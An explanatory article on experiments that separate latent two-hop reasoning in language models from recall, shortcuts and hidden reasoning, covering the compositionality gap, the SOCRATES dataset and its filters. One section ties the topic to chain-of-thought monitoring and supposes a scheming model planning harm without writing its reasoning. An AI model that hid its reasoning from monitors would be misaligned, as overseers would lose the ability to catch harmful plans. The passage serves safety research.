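# How experiments tell latent two-hop inference from recalled answers in language models

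## Recall, shortcuts and inference in a two-hop question

A two-hop question joins two facts through an intermediate answer that it does not name. Researchers use such questions to test whether a large language model can combine two learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. The test item is often an unfinished sentence, such as "In Scarlett Johansson's birth year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year, so the correct continuation is "United States". A model that gives this answer may have worked out the year and used it, met the finished answer in training, or guessed, and the output would be the same in each case.

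An entity is any person, place, date or thing that a fact is about, and a relation maps one entity to another.

- r1(e1) = e2: the birth year of Scarlett Johansson is 1984.
- r2(e2) = e3: the host country of the 1984 Summer Olympics is the United States.
- r2(r1(e1)) = e3: the host country of the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year is the United States.

The top two lines are single one-hop facts, and the bottom line is the composed fact. Johansson (e1) is the head entity, 1984 (e2) is the bridge entity, and the United States (e3) is the answer entity.

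### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text and automatically adjusts its parameters, typically billions of numbers, so that it predicts each next token a little better. These parameters store whatever the model has learned about Johansson or the Olympics. Researchers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen texts, to teach a pretrained model new facts or a new way of responding.

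A language model produces each token in a forward pass. The text enters as a list of vectors, one for each token, goes through a fixed stack of layers, and comes out as a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. Within a pass, the layers run in one direction only. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains that if the model looks up the first fact of a two-hop question in layer 20 but stores the second in layer 10, the bridge entity arrives too late to be used. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, or more often if the model stores some of them in several places.

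Chain of thought removes the difficulty. The model writes "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984" before it answers, and the year then enters the next forward pass at the first layer, like any other word of the prompt. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this explicit reasoning in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. They distinguish it from implicit reasoning, which stays inside the hidden states. Latent inference is implicit reasoning on a two-hop question, where the network works out the composed fact from the two single facts without writing the bridge entity.

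### Rival explanations of a right answer

The model may be recalling the composed fact. Its training text may include a trivia page saying that Johansson was born in the year of the Los Angeles Games, and the model may have stored a direct link from question to answer that doesn't involve 1984. This is hard to rule out because few outsiders can search a commercial model's training text. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of a model that names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for Taylor Swift's birth year. He thinks the answer is probably not memorized, but concedes that in general "often we do not know for sure".

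A model can also be right without having stored the composed fact. Johansson is American, so her name must appear near "United States" in many texts, and a model that has learned only this link will complete the sentence correctly by luck. This is a subject-object shortcut. A relation-object shortcut relies only on the words "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of", which favour the United States because it has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. The example is a poor test question, since both shortcuts lead to the correct answer. If it named Rihanna, a Barbadian singer born in 1988, the answer would be South Korea, and neither shortcut would help. Question sets such as the SOCRATES dataset are designed to keep only questions that these shortcuts don't answer.

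A model can also answer by writing out the intermediate steps, which is not latent inference. These steps are easy to spot when they appear in the reply, but some commercial models write reasoning that the user never receives. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, could not switch off reasoning in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he supplied the opening of the model's reply himself and marked every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The intermediary service may still have failed to send back some reasoning, and he put the chance that this seriously inflated his results at a bit under 10%. The evidence against it is that he capped replies at 20 tokens and that the model stayed near chance on four-hop questions, where written steps should have helped.

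The remaining explanation is latent inference, in which one layer computes the year, 1984, and a later layer retrieves who hosted the Games that year. More than one of these explanations can hold, even within a single model. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits.

### Many weak associations

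The list so far assumes that a model either passes through 1984 or does not. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, describe a possibility in between. Their example asks for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. A model might extract "yellow" and then "y", look up the letter directly, or rely on separate statistical associations between "y" and the words "banana", "color" and "letter". The intermediate possibility is that it could activate yellow, brown and green together, to different degrees, with each colour making its own first letter more likely.

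They tested this last possibility on questions about the birthplaces of celebrities, with four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each question they read off how strongly the middle layers favoured each of 117 countries, a vector A1, and tried to predict how strongly the output favoured each possible final answer, a vector A2, by the linear rule

A2 = Q2 · A1,

where the matrix Q2 depends on the second relation and not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way up the stack the countries accounted on average for more than half of the variance in the final scores. A similar pattern held for invented people, about whom the models knew nothing. The evidence is correlational, as Shalev and colleagues acknowledge, but it is difficult to explain by a link between one celebrity and one answer.

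If the same holds for Johansson, the model leans towards 1984 but also gives some weight to 1980, 1988 and 1996. The United States also hosted in 1996, so part of the support for the right answer could come through a wrong year. This process runs through intermediate answers and applies the same second step to every head entity, as inference should, but the network never settles on 1984 as Johansson's birth year. Shalev and colleagues compare it to spreading activation, a psychological theory in which one idea activates related ideas without any judgement of truth. Whether it counts as inference depends on how definite a bridge one requires, which no experiment can decide.

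It is still unclear how common the case is. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for traces of the intermediate answer in a small Llama 3 model on questions it got right. They found a clear trace of the opposite when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but no trace of the director when it was to give the birth year of a film's director. They scored the strength of the trace from 0 to 1, and 82% of all examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the halfway cases were a minority in this model. However, a missing trace may only mean that the method could not detect the intermediate answer.

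The order of events also doesn't always fit the two-step picture. In the model that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines, the bridge is readable by layer 5, before the second hop begins. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in large language models the final answer often becomes readable as early as the bridge or earlier, which fits poorly with any account in which the model must find the bridge before the answer.

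A question that appears to require two hops may require only one for the model. Greenblatt avoided questions such as "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" because text so often introduces Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that the phrase works almost as his name.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers try to separate the explanations by changing the question or the model and observing the answer. They can delete the head entity from the question, or choose questions whose composed fact never occurs in the training text. During the forward pass, they can replace the hidden state that carries 1984 with one that carries 1988, perhaps from a run on the Rihanna question. They can also edit the model's parameters so that it gives 1988 as Johansson's birth year. The entries below follow from the definitions, not from experiments. "Fails" means that the model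 no longer has a basis for the answer, although with Johansson it could still answer "United States" by default.

| Explanation | Head entity removed | Composed fact absent from training | Bridge replaced by 1988 inside the network | Stored birth year edited to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the composed fact | Fails | Fails | Still "United States" | Still "United States" |
| Subject-object shortcut | Fails | Succeeds if Johansson and the United States still appear together | Still "United States" | Still "United States" |
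| Relation-object shortcut | Succeeds | Succeeds | Still "United States" | Still "United States" |
| Written or hidden steps | Fails | Succeeds | "South Korea", if the change reaches the year that the model writes | "South Korea" |
| Latent inference | Fails | Succeeds | "South Korea" | "South Korea" |
| Many weak associations | Fails or weakens | May succeed | Partial shift towards "South Korea" | Depends on how many of the associations the edit reaches |

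Written steps and latent inference have almost identical rows in the table, so experimenters have to prevent written steps because they cannot detect them from the answers. Removing the head entity, Johansson, exposes only the relation-object shortcut. To expose a subject-object shortcut, experimenters have to keep her name and delete the mention of her birth year.

The column on training text is less decisive than it looks. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on single facts alone and found that the models failed on every composed question. After the researchers added trivial items that map each bridge entity to itself (e2 → e2), the models began to answer composed questions, though no composed fact had appeared in training.

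One might take this for latent inference, but a model too simple for inference did it too. In that model every token contributes a fixed score to every possible output, and the scores add up:

score(e1, r1, r2) = W(e1) + W(r1) + W(r2).

This sum has no step in which the network could find e2 and then look something up about it. Training gives e2 a high score for itself, from the trivial items, and a high score for e3, from the second fact. It also has to give e1 a high score for e2. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours solutions that reuse a few patterns, so e1 acquires e2's pattern of scores, including the high score for e3. The token r2 then raises the scores of all the answer entities above those of the bridge entities, so e3 scores highest. For the simplest case, with one first relation and one second relation, Lin and colleagues prove that this works with the trivial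 items but not without them.

The proof covers only the additive model, but GPT-2, a small standard language model, scored similarly, and its accuracy fell in step with the additive model's as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. After fine-tuning on single facts, larger pretrained models also assigned more probability to the right answer even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention an author. So a direct link from e1 to e3 can form even if no text ever stated the composed fact. If this counts as inference, it took place during training, and the model only looks up the result when it gets the question.

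### Why researchers draw the distinction

One practical reason concerns correcting stored facts. If a model derives the Olympic host from Johansson's birth year, a developer who changes the year also changes the host. If the model has stored the composed fact separately, the old answer remains, and the developer would have to find and correct each consequence separately. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Ju and colleagues that traced failed edits to "shortcut neurons", units that link the first entity directly to the last.

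The other reason is oversight. A person or a second program can check a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent, and this is more useful if the model can't do much reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues reason that if models could not manage even two hops silently, the longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful act would probably have to appear in writing too. That hope has weakened as newer models have improved at answering without written steps. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right this way and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, or 46% without the meaningless filler tokens he appended to give the model more room to compute. It is less clear how well results on trivia questions apply to dangerous plans. The facts a scheming model needs may already be in its prompt, or be much more closely connected than an actress and the Olympics, and Balesni and colleagues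 would prefer direct tests in which one model monitors another's written reasoning.

### Spurious success and spurious failure

Balesni and colleagues warn against two errors in interpreting such experiments. In a spurious success, the model answers correctly through memorization or a shortcut, and the experimenter credits latent inference. In a spurious failure, the model answers wrongly because the set-up is artificial and far from the way frontier models learn, and the experimenter concludes that the model cannot infer. Their own experiments showed the risk of a spurious failure, because models that could not combine two invented facts sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one.

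The precautions against the two errors conflict. Invented facts rule out memorization, but a model may represent them differently from facts it learned in pretraining. Real facts avoid that problem, but the model may have memorized the answers. Greenblatt used real facts and tried to make memorization unlikely by chaining unrelated subjects, for example by asking for the element whose atomic number is the age at which someone died. The questions also had enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. He guarded against spurious failure by checking that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could answer the single hops (99.7% correct) and the full questions when allowed to reason in writing (96.8%).

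## Testing whether the model knows each single fact

A model that gets the Johansson question wrong may never have learned that she was born in 1984, or where the Games took place that year. It then couldn't have combined the two facts, so the mistake is not evidence about composition. Experimenters therefore ask the model for each fact separately, and count a wrong answer as a two-hop failure only if the model gets both facts right. If a model instead completes the sentence correctly with "United States" but gives 1987 as Johansson's birth year, it probably didn't infer the answer from 1984 and more likely used a shortcut.

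### Compositionality gap and latent composability

Let K be the number of questions for which the model knows both single facts, and R the number of these on which it also gets the two-hop answer right. The compositionality gap is the share it gets wrong:

compositionality gap = (K − R) / K.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, define latent composability as the share the model gets right, after they discard two kinds of case. A case is guessable if the model still gives the right answer when the question omits the head entity ("In the year the person was born, ...") or the whole description of the bridge. It is unusable if the model lists several candidate answers, or writes the bridge entity before the final answer. If the discarded cases are x right answers, then

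latent composability = (R − x) / (K − x).

With x = 0 the two measures add up to 100%. Otherwise latent composability is lower than the gap alone would suggest.

In a made-up test of 1,000 two-hop questions, a model knows both facts for 400 questions and gets 100 of those right, so the gap is 300/400, or 75%. Of the 100 right answers, 50 are guessable and 10 are unusable. Excluding those 60 questions leaves 40 right answers out of 340, so latent composability is about 12%, lower than the 25% implied by the gap. If the model also gets 30 of the other 600 questions right, its overall accuracy is 13%, but neither the gap nor latent composability counts those 30 answers.

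Before examining hidden states, *Layer-Order Inversion* sorts questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of two to four facts, into three groups. A question is "correct" if the model got both the full question and every single fact right, "incorrect" if it failed only the full question, and "missing" if it failed the full question and at least one single fact. The table gives the paper's counts for two-hop questions, with two percentages calculated from them.

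| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Missing | Gap | Failure rate without the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 233 | 298 | 562 | 56% | 79% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 609 | 420 | 301 | 41% | 54% |

In about two-thirds of its wrong answers, GPT-J didn't know a single fact the question required. Checking for single facts also reduces Llama 3's lead from about 25 percentage points to 15. Much of that lead therefore came from knowing more facts. The three groups leave out cases where a model gets the two-hop answer right but fails a single fact, which the paper elsewhere calls a shortcut.

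### Measurements of the gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions in 17 categories. Fourteen categories ask about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its calling code or its name in Estonian. The other three ask who won the Masters golf tournament or the literature Nobel, or who was US president, in the celebrity's birth year. The gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. Larger models knew more single facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew. Some correct answers may have come from shortcuts, since Yang and colleagues found the celebrity and the answer together in a public training corpus for 85% of the questions.

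Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 tasks. One goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year, another adds 100 to a number and doubles the result, and another removes a word's last letter and spells the rest backwards. Each prompt contains ten solved examples and a new input. For the book task, the prompt lists ten titles, each followed by the author's birth year, and then an eleventh title. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed the composed task on 20% to 100% of the examples whose steps it could do separately. Its success rate on a task's separate steps did not predict its success rate on the whole task.

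A comparison of more models used 100 examples from each of four tasks. The gap fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2, another open model family. The improvement slowed as the models got larger, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama did no better than the 70-billion one.

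These prompts may exaggerate the difficulty of composing. They don't state the task, so a model that can do both steps may not infer from ten titles and ten years that it should give the author's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick ran the test again with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. Some of the gap in larger models therefore probably came from failure to infer the task. Changing only the layout of the examples made no significant difference.

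They also tested reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, with a budget of 2,000 tokens for those steps. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Neither improvement is evidence of latent inference, because the reasoning models could write down the intermediate answer. The cause of o4-mini's larger improvement is unclear, because OpenAI discloses little about the model and both OpenAI models can use external tools.

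More recent open models still have a large gap when they answer without reasoning. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built 200 two-hop chains from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped, for each model, any chain in which it got either single fact wrong. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models then composed only 37–64% of the remaining chains, a gap of 36–63%. In a control condition, the researchers put the facts into the prompt under invented names, among 16 decoy chains with the same relations, and every model composed all the chains. The models could evidently follow a two-step question, so the failures must come from working with facts stored in their parameters. When the models had to combine four facts from memory, their accuracy was 12% or less.

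### Comparing models on the same questions

Each model knows different facts, so each model's score is calculated from a different set of questions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o had 438 latent successes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 434, yet GPT-4o scored lower, at 7.6% against 8.4%. Dividing the successes by the scores gives about 5,800 questions for GPT-4o and about 5,200 for Claude.

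A model that knows more facts can even score lower. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 100 questions about famous people and composes 30 of them. A larger model knows the same facts and composes 40, but it also knows both facts for 200 questions about obscure people, of which it composes 20. The larger model scores 60/300, or 20%, against the small model's 30%, although it did better on the questions about famous people, the only ones for which both models know the facts.

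Comparative latent composability avoids this by using only questions for which every model in the comparison knows both facts, and excluding any that are guessable or unusable for at least one model. By this measure, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Khandelwal and Pavlick calculated each model's gap on the examples that model could do, so the fall they report from 72% to 39% reflects both a change in ability and a change in questions. If the facts that only large models know are harder to combine, the real improvement was greater.

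The drawback is that the remaining questions are mostly about famous entities, because those are the ones the weakest model knows. Keeping only known facts favors famous entities even with a single model, and the datasets already favor them. Detkov and colleagues sampled popular entities, and Khandelwal and Pavlick chose films by their number of votes on the film database IMDb. Yang and colleagues discarded single facts that none of their open models could answer, after finding that these were either obscure or wrongly recorded. But texts about famous people are more likely to state the composed fact, or to mention the head and answer entities together. So although the check rules out wrong answers caused by not knowing a single fact, it also makes it more likely that the model recalled its correct answers.

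### What counts as knowing a fact

Most experiments count a fact as known after the model gives one correct answer to one wording. Yang and colleagues wrote four templates for each relation, picked one at random for each fact, and kept its wording in the two-hop question. The single-fact prompt might be "Ryan Cayabyab's year of birth is", and the two-hop prompt "In Ryan Cayabyab's year of birth, the laureate of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was". Keeping the wording rules out rewording of the fact as a cause of two-hop failures, but it doesn't show how reliably the model retrieves the fact in a new context. Suppose a model retrieves each fact 80% of the time, independently, and never fails to combine what it has retrieved. It will get 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the two-hop questions right, and the experimenter will report a gap of 36% that comes entirely from failed retrieval.

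The wording of the two-hop question also affects the result. Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 chains for *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* and found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, recalled all 40 single facts. It composed 12 chains with one phrasing and 14 with another, so the gap between recalling the facts and composing them was 40% or 30%. When the three models in the study failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

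Scoring can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick required an exact match, and their dataset gives "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus", so a model that answers "genuine" would fail the step. Yang and colleagues ignored capitals and accents, and accepted any of an entity's Wikidata aliases anywhere in the output. This correctly counts "Kampuchea" as Cambodia, but the aliases of the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear", which could turn up in a wrong answer.

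A model can also get a single fact right by guessing. For example, it can place the University of Washington in the United States from the name alone, without having learned anything about the university. Rephrasing the question would not expose the guess, because the name suggests the same country each time. Yang and colleagues had two other models guess the country from the name alone and removed the case if either was correct. Their separate test for guessable cases would not have caught such guesses, because it omits the head entity only from the two-hop question.

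A model may recall a fact in only one direction, a weakness known as the reversal curse. It may complete "Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" with 1954, yet fail to name the laureate when given the year. The Cayabyab question goes from the year to the laureate, so the single-fact test must do the same. A test in the other direction could count the fact as known even if the model cannot recall it in the direction the question requires.

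All these choices affect the result. In another made-up example with 1,000 questions, the model knows both facts for 300 and composes them correctly for half of those. A lenient test of the single facts also admits 100 questions on which the model guessed at least one fact, and it gets only 10 of these right. A strict test, which requires correct answers to several wordings, admits only 120 of the 300. These questions involve the most familiar facts, which I assume the model composes more often, in 72 of the 120 cases.

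| Test of single facts | Questions admitted | Two-hop answers right | Gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 400 | 160 | 60% | ±5 points |
| Perfect | 300 | 150 | 50% | ±6 points |
| Strict | 120 | 72 | 40% | ±9 points |

With the lenient test, a wrong answer can count as failed composition when the model doesn't know one of the facts. The strict test leaves a small sample of unusually familiar facts, so its result is weak evidence about the other 180 questions.

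Even a perfect test would show only that the model can state each fact when asked. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models that could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday rarely gave the right answer when asked for the birthday of the person's friend, if the people came from a held-out group. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation based on small models trained from scratch. When such a model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own in training. Single-fact questions do not test that ability, so the model answers them correctly but fails the two-hop question.

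## Ruling out remembered and guessed answers to real-world questions

The single-fact check can't detect when an answer comes from a trivia page or from Johansson's nationality. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for real-world questions that a model could hardly answer without inference. Their dataset, SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), contains 7,232 two-hop questions. The researchers excluded every question whose head and answer entities appeared together in a very large sample of text, on the assumption that a model has no direct link between two names that never appeared together in its training text. A separate filter removes answers the model could have guessed.

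### Finding pairs that never met

Yang and colleagues first looked for relations that form chains whose conclusions people rarely write down. Many natural-sounding chains don't meet this requirement. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". An article about the song may well mention Yoko Ono, even if it doesn't call her the performer's wife, so a model could connect the song to her name without going through John Lennon. The question about Ryan Cayabyab from the previous section is less open to this shortcut, because few writers have had a reason to mention Cayabyab, a Filipino composer born in 1954, together with Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry Nobel that year.

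The test cases came from Wikidata, which stores facts in a form that a program can join. For example, a program can link anyone born in 1954 to something else that happened that year to make a question with a known answer.

Even an unlikely pair of head and answer entities may appear together somewhere in a model's training text. The developers of GPT-4o and Claude don't publish the training text for these models, so Yang and colleagues searched a proxy corpus of about 4.8 billion documents instead. They removed any question whose head and answer entities appeared together in even one document, whatever the document said about them. They also checked with Google Search, which covers many web pages outside the proxy corpus.

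The Johansson question fails this test because many pages mention both her and the United States. The Rihanna question would almost certainly fail too, since some of the 4.8 billion documents surely mention both Rihanna and South Korea, if only in a list of chart positions. But neither shortcut would lead a model from her name to South Korea, so the search removes some good questions along with the bad ones.

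### The guess filter

A model can guess without any link between head and answer, so the search for shared documents doesn't deal with guessing. For this, Yang and colleagues adopted a filter from Biran and colleagues. It is the test behind the guessable cases in the definition of latent composability, and it uses two shortened versions of the Olympics question:

- "In the person's birth year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" leaves out the head entity.
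- "In that year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of" leaves out the first relation as well.

Nobody can work out the year from either version, so a model that completes them with "United States" is giving its default answer. It might still have used 1984 when it answered the full question, but the experimenter can't tell and therefore drops the case. For the Rihanna question, the same default is wrong, so the experimenter keeps the case and counts "South Korea" in reply to the full question as a success.

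The filter works on each model separately, because models have different default answers. It also makes the remaining questions harder than average, because the model's default answer to each of them is wrong. A model that retrieves the year only weakly may fall back on that default and fail.

Neither shortened version keeps Johansson's name, so the filter can't expose a subject-object shortcut. SOCRATES relies on the document search for that.

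### Countries and years

The table shows latent composability for two models from 2024. When the bridge is a country, a question might link a university to its country and then to a fact about that country.

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores look like evidence that these models could barely reason latently at all. They mostly reflect the make-up of the dataset. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 have a year as bridge, which is 96.4%, and only 257 have anything else. If the same proportions hold among the questions that counted for Claude, the year questions contribute

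0.964 × 6.7% ≈ 6.5 percentage points

to its overall score. The other questions make up 3.6% of the total, so they can add at most 3.6 points. Claude's overall score therefore had to fall between 6.5% and about 10%, even if it had failed or solved every question without a year. Giving countries and years equal weight would produce 44.7% for Claude and 45.1% for GPT-4o, and would reverse their order.

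The country scores are based on at most 257 questions, so their margin of error is about 5 points or more. The difference between 82.6% and 84.5% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was better. The difference between the country and year scores is far too large to be due to chance.

Why it exists is less clear, but practice during training may be one reason. The small models in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* could use a fact as a second hop only if it had already served as one in training. Ordinary text often connects facts through a country, as when it goes from a person's birthplace to the language or currency used there, but much less often through a year. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* similarly links success to earlier compositional use. Nobody has shown that this explains the scores of GPT-4o or Claude, though.

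By the proportions above, roughly 330 of Claude's 434 latent successes came from the year questions, and some of these may not reflect two-hop inference. Suppose a model only vaguely associates Cayabyab with the 1950s and names a chemistry laureate of that decade at random. It will be right about one time in ten, which is more often than Claude was. The guess filter would not catch this, because both shortened questions leave out the name that suggests the decade. The single-fact check shows that the model can state the exact year when asked, but not that it used the exact year here. Shalev and colleagues described this case, in which an answer comes from many weak associations.

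Guessing from a vague idea of the region could hardly produce scores above 80% on the country questions. With five equally plausible countries, it would succeed 20% of the time. A more serious alternative explanation is the direct link that Lin, Chen and Xu found in their small models. A university strongly tied to Japan might take on Japan's associations in the same way, and a search for shared documents can't rule that out. However, Yang and colleagues found signs of the bridge inside the network more often for question types with higher scores, which counts in favour of inference.

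### How much the filters remove

Latent composability was about three times higher on a dataset without these filters. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is "illusory". That would follow if every answer lost through filtering had come from a shortcut, but the comparison doesn't show this.

In a made-up example of the difficulty, a model knows both single facts behind each of 1,000 questions. For 500 of these questions, the head and answer entities appear together in at least one document, and the model answers 250 correctly, 125 by inference and 125 by shortcut. For the other 500, the two entities never appear in the same document, and the model answers 50 correctly, all by inference.

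| Questions included | Right answers | Score | Share answered by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 17.5% |
| The 500 without a shared document | 50 | 10% | 10% |

The unfiltered score is three times the filtered one, as in the real comparison. The model infers the answer to 17.5% of the questions, so the unfiltered score is too high and the filtered one too low. Inference is more common here among entities that share documents. There is good reason to expect the same in real models, because such entities tend to be famous and a model gets more training on facts about them.

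The mix of bridges also affects the score. At Claude's rates for countries and years, a set with about 24% country questions and the rest year questions would score 25%, three times Claude's overall result on SOCRATES, even with no shortcuts. A fair comparison has to keep the mix constant and match the questions for how well the model knows the facts.

Yang and colleagues applied their audit to Compositional Celebrities, Press and colleagues' benchmark, by searching Dolma, an open corpus for training language models. They found the head and answer together for 85.3% of the questions, so fewer than 1,300 would pass this part of the SOCRATES test.

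Given the audit, a correct answer on that benchmark isn't evidence of inference without a further check. But the audit doesn't show that the GPT-3 models used shortcuts, because Dolma is not the text OpenAI trained them on, and a celebrity's page can contain the right answer for an unrelated reason, such as a calling code that matches someone's age. A shared document also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the models failed 40% of the questions whose single facts they knew, and only about 15% of all those questions had no shared document, then they failed at least 25% of the questions even though a shared document existed.

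### A model whose training text is public

A proxy corpus always leaves doubt about what text the model was trained on. Yang and colleagues could remove this doubt for OLMo 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released the full sequence of training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The researchers could therefore check whether the head entity and the answer appeared together in the actual training text, and see when the model first answered each question.

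OLMo got 13 of the 110 eligible cases right, or 12%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 19%. In 12 of the 13, the model learned the two-hop answer after learning both single facts.

A model that infers the composed fact should learn it after both single facts, since it can't combine facts it doesn't yet have, whereas a remembered answer could appear at any time. If the three items (two single facts and one composed fact) appeared in random order, the composed fact would come last in a third of cases, and the probability of that happening at least 12 times in 13 would be about 1 in 60,000.

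However, comparing the results with random order is a weak test, because two-hop questions are longer and stranger than single-fact questions, so a model might master them later even if it memorized the answers. The stronger evidence against memorization is that the pairs don't occur together in text that the researchers could search in full. The order also doesn't rule out a direct link like the one Lin and colleagues describe, because such a link develops from the single facts and so must also come after them. In the thirteenth case, where the two-hop answer came too early, the model may have made a lucky guess, or it may have known a single fact that the test failed to bring out.

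If a model learns two things between one checkpoint and the next, such a study can't detect which it learned first. For OLMo-2 1B, a later and smaller model in the series, the earliest public checkpoint comes after about 3 billion tokens. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a new training run from random parameters, with tests every 200 steps up to that point. The tests asked for comparisons between two entities, such as which is larger. A heuristic based on how frequent the entities are in the training data was detectable before the first public checkpoint. These comparisons had no second hop, but the result shows that a model can start answering from frequency before any of its public checkpoints.

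### What a search of the text can miss

The proxy corpus may still differ from the training data of GPT-4o and Claude. Their developers may have used licensed books, private data or pages that have since disappeared, and searching the 4.8 billion documents and Google would not find a pair that appeared together only in those sources.

Generated text is another gap. Pan and colleagues describe work by Abramov and colleagues, who found that natural text contains too few connected facts for models to learn multi-hop reasoning well, and added generated composed facts to make up for the shortage. A commercial developer who did the same could train a model on thousands of composed facts that have never appeared on a web page. If the developer built them from Wikidata, some might match SOCRATES questions. A program can easily produce the chain "birth year, then Nobel laureate", which people rarely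 write down.

Even when researchers have the full text, a search can fail because people refer to the same thing in different ways. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a document may call "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Searching only for the full name misses some of these documents, and adding the other names brings in pages about the city of Buffalo. In the paper's tests, as few as 27% of the passages retrieved by string search actually mentioned the entity.

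In a dataset like SOCRATES, a missed document leaves in a question that the model may have answered from memory. False matches remove questions unnecessarily, especially questions about entities with common names.

Gottesman and colleagues tried to avoid both errors by labelling the entities themselves. They labelled English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens) using three sources: editors' hyperlinks, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries, and another that works out what expressions such as "the team" refer to. Searching by these labels kept precision above 97%. Links and name matching account for at most 318 million of the about 400 million mentions, so at least a fifth came only from the program for indirect references.

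Many of these indirect mentions don't undermine the document test in SOCRATES, because a page that refers to "the team" has usually named the Buffalo Bills further up, so the search still finds it. Models also seem to learn less from indirect mentions, since Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly. The risk comes from documents that never use a name on the search list, for example because they are in another language.

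Whether two names share a document is also only an approximate guide to whether a model sees them together in training. Developers cut long documents into pieces, so names at opposite ends of an article may never appear in the same piece. Many also join unrelated documents to fill a training sequence, so Cayabyab and Pauling could appear in the same sequence even if no document mentions both. Such a coincidence would probably have little effect on the model, but only researchers with the exact training sequences can check for it.

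Other tools, such as OLMoTrace, start from the model's output. OLMoTrace searches the training text of the OLMo models for phrases that also occur in a given response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes its use on moral judgements by OLMo-2 32B, and warns that the matching passages may show where the model picked up a style of explanation rather than where it got the underlying knowledge. A more basic problem with two-hop questions is that the whole response may be a name such as "Linus Pauling", which matches every document about Pauling. The search therefore has to include the head entity as well as the answer, as in the test by Yang and colleagues.

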